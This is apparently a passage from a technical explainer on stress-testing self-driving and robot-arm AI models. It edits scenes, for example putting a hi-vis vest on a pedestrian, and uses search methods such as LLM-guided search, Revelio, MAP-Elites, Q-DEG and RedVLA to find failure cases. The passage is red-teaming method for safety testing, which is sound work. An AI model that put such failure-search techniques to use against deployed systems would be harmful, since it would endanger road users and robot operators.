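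The map shows where a pedestrian is but not what they are wearing. The most direct way to add a vest would be to edit the first image and rely on OmniDreams to carry the vest into later frames. Its single-camera version can refer back to the first image and about the last 24 frames, which is less than a second of video. If the pedestrian were out of view in the first image, the model would have no vest to copy. It would also help for the car to meet the pedestrian early in the rollout, because the video becomes less realistic over time. In 20-second rollouts, a measure of the difference from real footage rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

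Generating frames in groups also limits how quickly the car can react. In one set of tests, the driving models could change their plans only every 533 milliseconds. A car at 40 km/h covers almost 6 metres in that time, so a late reaction to a pedestrian may be partly caused by the simulator. The delay is the same with and without the vest, but it makes a scene less useful if the car has very little time to stop.

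OmniDreams needs a lot of computing power. On one NVIDIA GB300 processor, it can generate 68 frames per second for one camera but only 12 for each of four cameras. With 16 processors, the four-camera version reaches 105.

NVIDIA's researchers compared OmniDreams with NuRec on 501 scenes, changing only the source of the camera images. Four driving systems ranked in the same order with both on total collisions and off-road incidents. But three of the four were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and its performance, not very surprisingly, fell as cameras were removed. The result supports using OmniDreams to compare models, but it is weaker evidence about whether a small detail such as a vest will have a realistic effect.

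### What else could change with the vest

The table shows what could go wrong with the vest edit under each method.

| Possible difference | Game engine | Reconstructed street | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape and walk | Same if the tester changes only the clothing | Different if the tester inserts another person | May change slightly, even during the clip |
| Shadow | The engine recalculates it | The old shadow may remain on the ground | Usually believable, but may differ from the original |
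| Reflectivity | Needs a special material | Mostly fixed by the light in the recording | Depends on what the model learned about such clothing |
| Flicker between frames | Usually slight | More likely away from the recorded path | A serious risk |
| Background | Same | Gaps may appear where the old pedestrian stood | Anything may change |

Reflectivity is a problem for all three methods. A vest from a daytime recording will not light up properly in a night scene, and a generative model may make the reflective strips glow even when no headlights are pointing at them. Daylight may be a sensible choice for a first test, since the vest's colour matters more than its strips then.

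CARLA gives the cleanest comparison, but a reconstructed street is better if the driving model needs realistic images. A generative editor is useful for trying many edits quickly, as long as the tester checks the results carefully.

### One pipeline's bad edits

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* used a simple generative method that edits one still image per scene. An object detector first listed the objects in the front-camera image. A VLM then proposed at most one edit, and software checked the proposal against a list of ten permitted changes to traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Finally, a diffusion model edited the image. The planner, which used one camera and had no language model, received the original and edited images in turn, with the same recent motion and route.

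The 1,000 scenes yielded 615 edits, of which the most common were turning a green light red (193), adding a pedestrian (145) and turning a red light green (95). Of the 385 scenes without an edited image, 21 had invalid proposals, and in the rest the VLM found nothing suitable to change. The list of permitted edits did not include changes to clothing.

Not all 615 edits were good ones. The researchers give examples of three problems:

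- **Unrealistic edits.** In one image, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted some parked cars.
- **Irrelevant edits.** In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path.
- **Edits without an effect on behaviour.** In a third, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter.

An unrealistic edit should not count in a test, because the planner might be reacting to the missing cars. The other two cases are less clear. A pedestrian on the pavement is irrelevant if the researcher wants to see braking, but a tester checking for overreactions needs one. If a planner hardly responds to an obvious stop sign, the edit may have worked and the planner may be at fault.

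A tester should therefore decide whether an edit is good before seeing how the driving model responded. Throwing out edits that had no effect would make the model seem more responsive than it is. In a test where the model should ignore the change, throwing them out would make harmless edits look dangerous.

### Catching unintended changes

Automatic detectors can check whether the edit worked and whether important objects are still there. To judge LangDriveCTRL's edits, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a VLM, to compare frames from the original and edited videos. Soroco and colleagues use separate software to find lane markings, crossings and vehicles and check that they keep their shape. Problems with these objects are common. In their comparisons, one editing method added a yellow traffic light that wasn't in the original and a vehicle that suddenly disappeared.

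A detector can miss problems that a driving model might react to. When NVIDIA's researchers switched OmniDreams to a faster component for producing the final images, the measured difference from real video rose from 24.8 to 45.4, but the detectors' scores fell only slightly, from 0.828 to 0.813 for lanes and from 0.400 to 0.376 for vehicles.

A detector may also find a pedestrian in a dark coat but miss the same pedestrian after an edit adds a hi-vis vest. The edited image may be bad, or the detector may have the same weakness that the tester is looking for in the driving model. A person should check these images, because discarding them all could remove the most important cases.

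Image comparison is better for finding changes in the background. The tester marks the area the edit may affect, including the pedestrian's shadow and any reflection on a wet road, and measures the difference between the two images everywhere else. In CARLA the difference should be close to zero. A generative editor usually changes the whole image slightly, so the tester has to decide how much change is acceptable.

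This comparison works only if the camera is in the same place in both versions. In a closed-loop test, the images will differ as soon as the car brakes earlier in one version. The tester can avoid this by saving one path and replaying it in both versions, as NVIDIA's researchers did when they compared renderers. For video, the tester should also compare how much each version changes from frame to frame, because the vest in an edited clip could shift between orange and yellow even if every frame looks fine by itself.

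Human reviewers can spot strange details that nobody thought to write a check for. Soroco and colleagues asked 44 people to compare videos from four editing methods. People preferred HorizonComposer for keeping the original content intact in 46% of answers, and the next best method in 33%. Such comparisons help with choosing an editor, but the best of four videos may still have a serious fault. To check a vest edit, it would be better to show reviewers one video at a time and ask what the pedestrian is wearing and whether anything looks wrong. Reviewers should not know which videos are edited or how the driving model behaved.

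### Using a placebo edit

Even if an edited video passes all these checks, the driving model may respond to differences that people and detectors miss. A placebo edit can measure this. The tester runs the scene through the same editing process without changing its meaning, for example by replacing the dark coat with another dark coat. If the car then drives differently, the editing process is a likely cause.

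Zhan and colleagues included a comparison of this kind, although they do not call it a placebo. They used CompoSIA to regenerate driving videos without edits, and then made edited versions. They tested Epona, a planner that works directly from camera images, in open loop. The figures are averages for plans covering one, two and three seconds.

| Video | Distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
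|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.42 m | 0.35% |
| Regenerated without an edit | 1.65 m | 0.59% |
| Regenerated with an object's appearance changed | 2.19 m | 0.75% |

The collision rate was 0.35% in the original recordings, 0.59% in videos regenerated without an edit, and 0.75% when an object's appearance was also changed. Regeneration therefore accounts for 0.24 of the 0.40 percentage point increase, or 60%, and the change of appearance for only 0.16. These are small differences between low rates, so the 0.16 might be partly due to chance.

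The placebo matters less when an edit has a large effect. When Zhan and colleagues changed the positions or movements of other road users, the collision rate rose to 2.89%, far above the rate from regeneration alone. A change of clothing probably has a smaller effect, so a test of a vest needs the placebo.

A good placebo should go through every step of the real edit. For CompoSIA, the tester should paste in a picture of someone in a similar dark coat, because regenerating the video without an edit does not test the effect of pasting in a new picture. In a reconstructed street, the tester could remove the pedestrian and put the same person back. In CARLA, they could replace the pedestrian with a copy in a new dark coat.

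Replacing one dark coat with another may still be easier for a generative editor than adding a bright vest with reflective strips, so the vest version could contain more faults than the placebo. One solution is to do the edit in reverse as well, using recordings of people in real hi-vis vests and changing the vests to dark coats. If the car drives worse with the vest in both sets of scenes, the editing is unlikely to be the reason, because in the second set the vest is real and the coat is the edit.

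## Searching for the changes that cause failures

Suppose a tester has 20 garments, 10 positions for the pedestrian, 5 distances, 6 weather settings and 50 scenes. That makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 6 × 50 = 300,000 combinations. If a rollout lasts 20 seconds and the simulator runs in real time, running each combination once takes 69 days on one machine, and running each five times takes almost a year. Extra machines help, but adding a second pedestrian with the same choice of garments raises the count to six million. In practice, a tester can try only a small fraction of the combinations and needs a good way to choose which ones to run.

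### The random baseline

The simplest method is to pick combinations at random, with each one equally likely. If one combination in 1,000 makes the car fail, 1,000 random tests will find one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they will find none.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how common failures are. A guided search concentrates on bad cases, so its failure rate mostly reflects how well the search works. It therefore makes sense to make some of the tests random even when a better search is available.

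A guided search is worth using only if it finds more failures than random sampling does with the same number of rollouts. The total has to include all of the search's rollouts, even early ones that only help it get started. Luck affects both methods, so a tester should repeat the comparison a few times.

The range of the random changes also matters when comparing search methods, because a weak random baseline can make any other search look good. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models that control robot arms, not cars. They gave each search method 3,200 rollouts to find scenes that a model failed sometimes but not always. Small random changes to the normal scene caused few failures in the two stronger models. When the researchers sampled evenly from the whole permitted range, the models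 often failed every time, and for one model this wider sampling found no scenes that it failed only sometimes.

### Scoring an edit against the unedited scene

A guided search needs a score to decide which results to follow up. Using the failure rate in the edited scene as that score draws the search towards scenes that the model cannot handle even without the edit.

In an invented example, the car fails in 18 of 20 rollouts of scene A with a pedestrian in a dark coat, and in 19 of 20 with the same pedestrian in a vest. In scene B it fails in 1 of 20 with the coat and 9 of 20 with the vest. A search that looks only at the edited scenes will prefer A, where the failure rate is 95%, although the vest made almost no difference there. The score should therefore be:

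score = failure rate with the edit − failure rate without the edit

Scene A now scores 5 percentage points and scene B scores 40.

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoMEGA, a tool that searches for a scene and a change to it that together break a rule about how the car's behaviour should compare before and after the change. For example, a rule might be that the steering stays about the same when the weather changes, or that the car slows down when visibility gets worse. CoCoMEGA scores each combination of scene and change by how badly the car breaks the rule, so it can find needless hard braking as well as collisions. In tests of the Interfuser driving system in the CARLA simulator, it found more severe and more varied violations than the methods it was compared with.

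If the editing software itself might affect how the car drives, the tester should subtract the result for a placebo edit rather than the result for the original scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* applies the same idea to text, subtracting the effect of merely rewording the model's reasoning in each scene.

A difference in failure rates can still provide little guidance for a search. Four rollouts can produce only five possible failure rates, and early in a search most measured rates will be zero. A continuous measure such as passing distance provides more guidance. If the car passes 3 metres from a pedestrian in a dark coat and 1.2 metres from the same pedestrian in a vest, similar edits are worth trying even though the car hit nobody.

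The tester can compare all 20 garments with the same unedited scene, so the full set of 300,000 combinations needs only 15,000 unedited versions, or 5% more tests. But if the car happens to do unusually well in an unedited scene, all 20 garments will look more harmful than they are, so each unedited scene should get more rollouts than any single edit. The tester can also run the unedited scenes first and drop those where the car always fails, since no edit could get a positive score there.

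### Letting a language model propose edits

A language model can run a search by proposing edits and revising them when it gets the results. For clothing, the loop might go like this:

1. The tester gives the language model a list of permitted changes and the scores from some random tests.
2. The model proposes ten edits, with a reason for each.
3. Software rejects any edit that breaks the rules.
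4. The simulator runs the remaining edits and their unedited versions.
5. The model receives the scores and proposes ten more.

A language model is useful for this search because it already has a lot of general knowledge about streets and cameras. If a jacket with reflective strips causes a failure, the language model might suggest a reflective school bag next, whereas a purely numerical search would have no basis for connecting the two. The language model's reasons for trying an edit are only guesses, though, and a failure does not prove them right.

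The feedback in step 5 makes this a search. Without it, the model generating scenarios can keep rewording the same idea. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes generators that include unsuccessful scenarios in the next prompt and explain why they were unsuccessful.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) splits the search between two language models. A cheaper model writes scenarios in batches of ten, giving the positions and speeds of the vehicles around the car. Software tracks how many of the last ten scenarios caused a collision and how quickly. When these figures stop improving, a stronger model reads the recent results and writes new instructions for the cheaper one. Each run has 45 rounds, so it can test up to 450 scenarios.

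In CARLA, 90.8% of the resulting scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 64.0% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback, and 79.1% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that alters and recombines earlier scenarios. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, averaging 179 against 136, but its results varied much more. Feedback therefore seems to help a language model, but it is unclear whether a language model is better than an older kind of search. Ghazal and colleagues did not test whether one model that received the results could have done as well as two.

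The researchers counted a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the two seconds before it, the car had either enough room ahead to brake or at least 5 metres of space to the side. By this rough test, which they call weak evidence, about 60% of the collisions were avoidable. We may learn little about the driving system from the other 40%. The study changed how vehicles moved but not how anything looked, and neither of the two driving systems was a vision-language model.

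*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, includes a vision-language driving model, LMDrive. To create dangerous scenarios, a language model gets a description of a normal scene along with traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of crash. It proposes one dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck, but gets no information about what happens next. A separate program adjusts the paths of nearby vehicles so that they block the self-driving car's view and leave it less room.

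LMDrive's driving score was 87.7 in the normal scenes, 83.7 with the dangerous road user, and 80.4 when the other vehicles' paths were also adjusted. The reported spread in these scores ranged from 2.4 to 5.5 points, so neither drop is much larger than the variation between results.

### Revelio's two search methods

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2026) presents Revelio, which searches for combinations of ordinary street features that cause a VLM to choose the wrong action. It uses 30 features, including pedestrians, cyclists, barriers, traffic lights, fog and whether an object is near or far. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) combinations, although rules remove impossible ones, such as an object that is both near and far.

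For each combination, CARLA renders five different images. For each image, the VLM must choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. Its prompt specifies that it is driving at 15 mph and that everything else is stationary. A set of rules determines the correct answer. If the VLM is wrong on at least three of the five images, the combination counts as a failure mode. Each search is limited to 1,000 answers, enough for 200 combinations.

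**Beam search** builds combinations one feature at a time. It tests single features, keeps the five best candidates, adds each compatible feature to each of them, tests the results and again keeps five. It stops at combinations of five features or when the budget runs out. "Best" here means a high failure rate with a penalty for being similar to a candidate that the search has already kept:

value = failure rate − λ × highest similarity to a kept candidate

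Similarity is the number of features two combinations share, divided by the number of distinct features across the two. λ sets the size of the penalty. In an invented example with λ at 0.75, the search has already kept "cyclist, fog". The combination "cyclist, rain" fails 80% of the time. It shares one of three distinct features with the kept combination, so its value is 0.8 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.55. The combination "barrier, wet road" fails 60% of the time but shares no features with the kept combination, so its value is 0.6 and the search keeps it next.

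Beam search can miss a combination of features that are dangerous only together, because it drops features that look harmless early in the search. It can also leave few tests for larger combinations. With 30 features, testing single features and pairs could use up to 175 of the 200 tests.

**Thompson sampling on a Gaussian process** can go directly to a combination that beam search would never reach. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of every combination, including untested ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes similar combinations have similar failure rates, so if the VLM does badly with a cyclist in fog, the predicted failure rate rises for other combinations that contain a cyclist or fog.

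Thompson sampling uses these predictions to choose the next test. It randomly draws one possible set of failure rates from the Gaussian process's predictions and tests the combination with the highest rate in that draw. The result is used to update the Gaussian process before the next draw. For example, if one combination has a predicted failure rate of 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another has 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the second will come out higher in about one draw in six, assuming the two predictions are independent. Most tests therefore go to combinations with high predicted failure rates, and some go to combinations whose predictions are uncertain.

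Revelio first uses half its budget on beam search, which gives the Gaussian process about 100 results to learn from. It then chooses the other 100 combinations one by one.

The table shows the percentage of the 200 combinations that were failure modes in the driving tests. "Thinking" is the amount of reasoning Gemini could do before answering.

| Model | Random | Beam search | Thompson sampling |
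|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 3.5% | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low thinking | 1.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high thinking | 1.5% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% |

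Both methods beat random sampling for every model, and they helped most where failures were rare. For Gemini with low thinking, random sampling found 2 failure modes and Thompson sampling found 32. The relative gain was smaller for Haiku, from 76 to 121, because almost any method finds failures in a model that fails so often. The results also carried over fairly well to new images. On retesting, the ten worst combinations that Thompson sampling found for Gemini with medium thinking caused failures 96% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those from random sampling.

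Some failures were missed hazards. For example, Qwen continued on a green light towards a dumpster in its lane and described the dumpster as being on the pavement. Others were overreactions, such as Sonnet's emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog. Revelio's score counts both as wrong answers, so a tester has to sort the failures afterwards to find out which kind is more common.

Failures found in one model often appeared in others. The ten worst combinations of changes for Gemini with medium thinking made the other four models fail 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 45% for random combinations. A tester could therefore search on a cheap model and use the results as a starting point for testing an expensive one.

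The Gaussian process in these experiments measured similarity by counting shared features. In its basic form, this is the same as giving each feature a fixed contribution and adding these up, so the model cannot learn that two features are dangerous only together. But Chaudhary and colleagues found that features do interact. An obstruction with a traffic cone had a failure rate of only 5.7%, against a baseline of 39.7%. A model that accounted for pairs of features might find more failures, although it would also need more data.

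Revelio's results apply to single decisions by general-purpose VLMs, not to closed-loop driving. Its score also has no unedited scene as a baseline. Haiku gave wrong answers in 45% of the random tests, so some of its failure modes may come more from the model's general weakness at this task than from the particular combination.

### Quality-diversity search

Both of Revelio's methods can spend many tests on variations of one bad combination, despite the similarity penalty in beam search. Quality-diversity search prevents this by dividing the possible scenes into a grid and keeping only the worst failure in each cell. The result is a map of where failures occur. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which works as follows, according to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020):

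1. Start with an empty grid, test some random edits, and put each one in the cell it belongs to.
2. Copy an edit from the grid and change something about it.
3. Test the new edit and find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it has a higher score than the edit already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to find failures in robots that infer what a human operator wants. MAP-Elites searched the possible scenarios more effectively than random simulation or methods that only maximised a score.

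A tester can do a small run for a driving model by hand. Each row of the grid is an object that the tester changes, and each column is the object's distance from the car. The score is the number of failures in ten rollouts with the edit minus the number in ten rollouts without it. All the scores below are invented.

| Test | Where the edit came from | Edit | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
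| 1 | Random | Pedestrian in a hi-vis vest, 20 m | +2 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 2 | Random | Cyclist in a rain cape, 10 m | +1 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 3 | Random | Van with a large advert, 40 m | 0 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 4 | Test 1, moved closer | Pedestrian in a hi-vis vest, 10 m | +4 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 5 | Test 4, new clothing | Pedestrian in a bear costume, 10 m | +3 | Discarded, because +4 is higher |
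| 6 | Test 2, new wearer | Pedestrian in a rain cape, 10 m | +6 | Replaces the vest from test 4 |
| 7 | Test 3, moved closer | Van with a large advert, 20 m | +1 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 8 | Test 2, moved further away | Cyclist in a rain cape, 20 m | +3 | Stored in an empty cell |

After eight tests the grid looks like this:

| Changed object | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's clothing | Rain cape, +6 | Hi-vis vest, +2 | Not tested |
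| Cyclist's clothing | Rain cape, +1 | Rain cape, +3 | Not tested |
| Parked van | Not tested | Advert, +1 | Advert, 0 |

The worst edit, the pedestrian in a rain cape, came from a cyclist edit that scored only +1. A search that built only on its highest-scoring edits would probably have kept trying vests and costumes on the pedestrian. The grid kept the cyclist edit because it was the best result in its cell, so the search could later build the rain-cape edit from it.

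The run took 80 rollouts with edits and 60 without, because the three pedestrian edits at 10 metres shared one unedited scene. The bear costume caused three extra failures but does not appear in the grid, so the tester should keep a full record of every test. Because each cell keeps its highest score, it tends to keep scores that were high by chance, so the entries need retesting.

### Quality-diversity search on robot arms

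Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, applies this idea to VLAs that pick up objects and put them down. Its main tests used ten tasks in a simulator, and a smaller test used a real arm. Q-DEG can change 25 numbers, which set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and of reflections. Each scene gets four rollouts, so a budget of 3,200 rollouts covers 800 scenes.

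Q-DEG records the activity inside the VLA at the start of each rollout, reduces it to two numbers, and uses these as the axes of a 100-by-100 grid. Two scenes belong in different cells if the model represents them differently at that point. The tester doesn't have to guess which features matter, but the axes don't correspond to simple features such as distance, and the two numbers keep only about half of the variation in the model's activity. A grid with clothing on one axis and distance on the other would be much easier for a developer to read.

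Q-DEG proposes new scenes with an optimiser called CMA-ES, which draws scenes from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually shifts the distribution towards those with the highest rewards. Every cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and a scene's reward is the amount by which its failure rate exceeds its cell's threshold. After each scene, the threshold moves a tenth of the way up to that failure rate. For example, a scene with a failure rate of 75% in a new cell gets a reward of 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene with the same failure rate in the same cell gets 0.675. Because the reward shrinks with each repeat, the search shifts towards new discoveries.

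The three VLAs succeeded in 96% to 98% of rollouts on the normal tasks, but for each model, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes where the model sometimes failed. CMA-ES without the grid found about as many for two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Failures were harder to find for the third model, π0.5, and Q-DEG found more of them, and a wider variety, than CMA-ES did.

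The variety was useful for training. The researchers trained each model further on its own successes in the difficult scenes. For one model, OpenVLA-OFT, the average success rate across normal and difficult scenes rose from 61% to 79% with Q-DEG's scenes and to 65% with those from plain CMA-ES.

None of this shows that the method would work as well on driving models, and one of its rules would be a mistake in a clothing test. Q-DEG gives a score of zero to any scene where all four rollouts fail, partly to avoid impossible scenes. But suppose a car always stops for a pedestrian in a dark coat and always hits the same pedestrian in a vest. Q-DEG would give the vest scene a zero, even though it might be the most serious failure in the test. A difference score does not need this rule, because the unedited scene already shows that the car can stop in time.

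### Using the model's normal behaviour to guide the search

A search can use fewer tests by first observing the model in the unchanged scene. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with robot arms before adding a physical hazard to the otherwise normal scene.

The method first records the robot arm's path during a normal task, then places an object, such as a knife, where the arm usually travels or grasps. If the arm doesn't do anything unsafe, the software finds the relevant point on its path and moves the object about a centimetre towards it. For a collision, the relevant point is the one closest to the object. If the move would make objects overlap or the scene collapse, the software halves the step until the position is valid. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the unsafe behaviour occurs.

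Across six VLAs, these attacks had average success rates between 64.9% and 95.5%. The lowest figure was for OpenVLA, which was also the worst at the normal tasks. Its low figure may reflect poor task performance rather than greater safety, since an arm that cannot do its job may never reach the hazard. On real arms, two of the models succeeded in more than 90% of normal attempts, but the added objects caused unsafe behaviour in over 80% of trials.

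Those rates partly reflect the repeated attempts, because a failure that appears once during a search may not appear again. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the finished scenes for π0.5 on the same model, a single attempt caused the unsafe behaviour 59.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% in the main results.

RedVLA puts a knife on top of the target object, which changes what the robot ought to do, so it does not test appearance. But a driving tester could borrow its idea of looking at the normal path first. Ten positions and five distances give 50 places for a pedestrian. If the car needs to react in only five of them, testing clothing only in those five cuts the 300,000 combinations to 30,000. However, this would find only missed hazards, not overreactions.

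### How searches go wrong

A search selects whatever raises its score, including things the tester never meant to reward, and a more effective search is more likely to find them.

The search can drift into implausible scenes. If each new edit is a small change to the last, a few dozen steps can turn a normal coat into something nobody would wear. A fixed list of garments prevents this, but the search can still combine them with odd positions or movements. Zhao and colleagues repair invalid scenes with the smallest change that restores the task, such as moving a bowl back beside a plate, and subtract the size of that change from the score. This penalty leads the optimiser to propose fewer invalid scenes.

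Making a scene more extreme doesn't always make it harder. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the paths of four background vehicles, the tested cars crashed in 82.0% of scenarios in the main tests. With six background vehicles, they crashed in 78.1%. The researchers suspect that the traffic became so chaotic that the tested cars drove more cautiously. They also asked 30 licensed drivers to rate videos of the scenarios for plausibility, and the videos scored 4.77 out of 5. A tester could also ask drivers to rate the edits that a search ranks highest, but checking plausibility before running the edits would avoid running implausible ones.

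A search can also find the same failure many times. If it reports 200 failures, all of them might involve one jacket at one crossing. Ghazal and colleagues therefore count how many distinct groups their collisions fall into, ignoring small differences in speed. Even that count can overstate the variety. If a model fails when a vest appears in fog, in rain and on a wet road, the search will list three combinations, although the vest alone may cause all three failures. The tester can check by removing the fog or rain and seeing whether the failure remains.

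Rendering faults are harder to guard against because they can look like real discoveries. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) mentions a black belt that a model can overlook in simulation because of similar colours. Even a few faults can greatly affect the results. Suppose 1% of edited scenes have a serious fault, such as a vest that flickers, and the car fails in half of those but in only 2% of the others. In a random sample, about a fifth of all failures would come from the faulty 1%. In a guided search the share would be higher, because flickering vests would score well and the search would generate more of them.

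A difference score does not solve this, because the fault appears only in the edited version and a placebo edit may not share it. The tester should therefore look at the highest-scoring scenes while the search is still running. If several have the same fault, fixing the editor and starting again is better than deleting those scenes at the end, when much of the search will already have gone into them.

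## Comparing edited and unedited scenes to rule out noise

Suppose a car fails in 30% of rollouts of a street scene, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. A tester runs the scene once with the pedestrian in a dark coat and once in a hi-vis vest. The chance that the car passes with the coat and fails with the vest is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Across 100 such scenes, the vest will seem to cause about 21 failures and prevent about 21 others, although it has no effect.

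Repeating both versions makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose the tester runs each version five times and blames the vest only if the car fails at least four times with the vest and at most once with the coat. If the true failure rate is still 30% in both, the probabilities are:

- at least four failures in five runs with the vest: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.031
- at most one failure in five runs with the coat: 0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.528
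- both together: 0.031 × 0.528 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

The rule is so strict that it misses many real effects. If the vest raises the failure rate from 10% to 70%, the scene will meet the rule just under half the time. The rule is sensible for picking out a few reliable examples, but the tester has to combine results from many scenes to estimate the vest's overall effect.

### Where the noise comes from

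Some of the noise comes from randomness in the driving model. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) usually sampled six paths from Alpamayo 1.5 for each situation.

A slow model can also add noise through timing. In their setup, each plan took 2.3 seconds to compute. If the simulated street kept moving in the meantime, a car at 40 km/h would travel about 26 metres before the plan took effect. The delay would vary with the computer's load, and it might grow if a costume led the model to write a longer explanation. CARLA's synchronous mode avoids this by making the simulator wait for the model.

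The simulator can vary between runs even without a driving model. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, sent cars and pedestrians along fixed paths at a T-junction in CARLA. They used synchronous mode and a fixed time step, repeated each of six tests 1,000 times, and put different amounts of extra load on the computer. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats at every moment. The table gives the largest value in each test.

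| Road users | Collision | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | None | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars | Car and car | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | None | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | Car and pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians | None | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians | Pedestrian and pedestrian | Almost zero | Almost zero |

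Chance and colleagues considered deviations of up to 1 cm acceptable. CARLA stayed within that limit only when they kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision. In the test with the 59 cm result, the car that was not in the collision also started to vary, about five seconds later. Large deviations can also be rare. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three were off by more than about 10 cm. A tester who made only 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

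The researchers suspect that a busy computer runs its tasks in a different order each time. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), a study of a small mobile robot, also lists rounding errors among the causes. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding errors are identical whenever the calculations happen in the same order, so changes in the order are probably the underlying cause.

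Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a driving system without a language model. In 40 of the scenarios (31.3%), the number of collisions, red-light violations or other faults varied between runs. At one four-way junction, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes hit another car, and sometimes got stuck facing it. In another run, it got stuck, then tried to drive through and hit both the other car and a motorcyclist.

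The same driving system would probably be more consistent in a short clothing test. Each of these scenarios involved around five minutes of driving in traffic, which gives small differences time to grow. The researchers also counted a scenario as inconsistent if the car ran one red light in some runs and two in others, even though it failed every time. They found no inconsistent scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator.

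*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports an even clearer case in CARLA. The same scene was run five times with the same random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random numbers. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then diverged into two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

For a clothing test, it therefore makes sense to end each rollout at the first collision. This removes the noisiest data and loses little, since the car has already failed. Some noise will remain, because the runs at the four-way junction differed in whether a collision happened at all.

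Testers sometimes discard scenes that give inconsistent results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) says there are few other remedies and proposes running each test in two simulators, prioritizing results on which they agree. That would help with a fault in one simulator's physics. But discarding every scene with mixed results is a bad idea in a clothing test, because a small effect is most likely to show in scenes where the car barely manages to stop.

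### Why equal seeds stop matching

A program given the same seed produces the same random numbers in the same order, so both versions of a scene should begin with the same traffic. The traffic can start to differ as soon as the car behaves differently.

In an invented example, a simulator uses one sequence of random numbers for all the background traffic. In the version with the dark coat, the third number decides whether a van changes lane. In the version with the vest, the car brakes earlier and the driver behind has to react, which uses up the third number. The van now gets the fourth number and stays in its lane. From then on, the traffic differs between the two versions, even though the tester used the same seed.

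The tester can reduce this problem by giving each road user a separate sequence of random numbers, but other drivers still react to the car. If it brakes for the vest, the cars behind it slow down and the van may find a gap that was not there before. The driving model has a similar problem, because the same random numbers can lead to quite different paths when combined with different images.

Using the same seed for both versions is still useful because it matches the scene until the car first reacts. This works best when the car meets the pedestrian early in the rollout. A single seed could happen to produce unusually easy or difficult traffic, so the tester should run both versions with the same set of several seeds.

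Testers can also check how the traffic moved. When Bulat and colleagues tested left turns across oncoming cars, the gaps between the cars did not always match the ones they had requested, so they measured the real gaps from the recordings and used only the part before the test car entered the oncoming lane. For a vest test, the tester could compare the positions of nearby vehicles when the pedestrian comes into view. Any difference at that point comes from the simulator, not from the car's reaction to the vest.

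### Running the comparison

A full comparison might go like this:

1. Choose the scenes, the seeds and the definition of failure.
2. Fix the software versions and the simulator's time step, turn on synchronous mode, and keep the computer below 75% load.
3. Run both versions of each scene the same number of times, alternating between them so that a busy period on the computer affects both.
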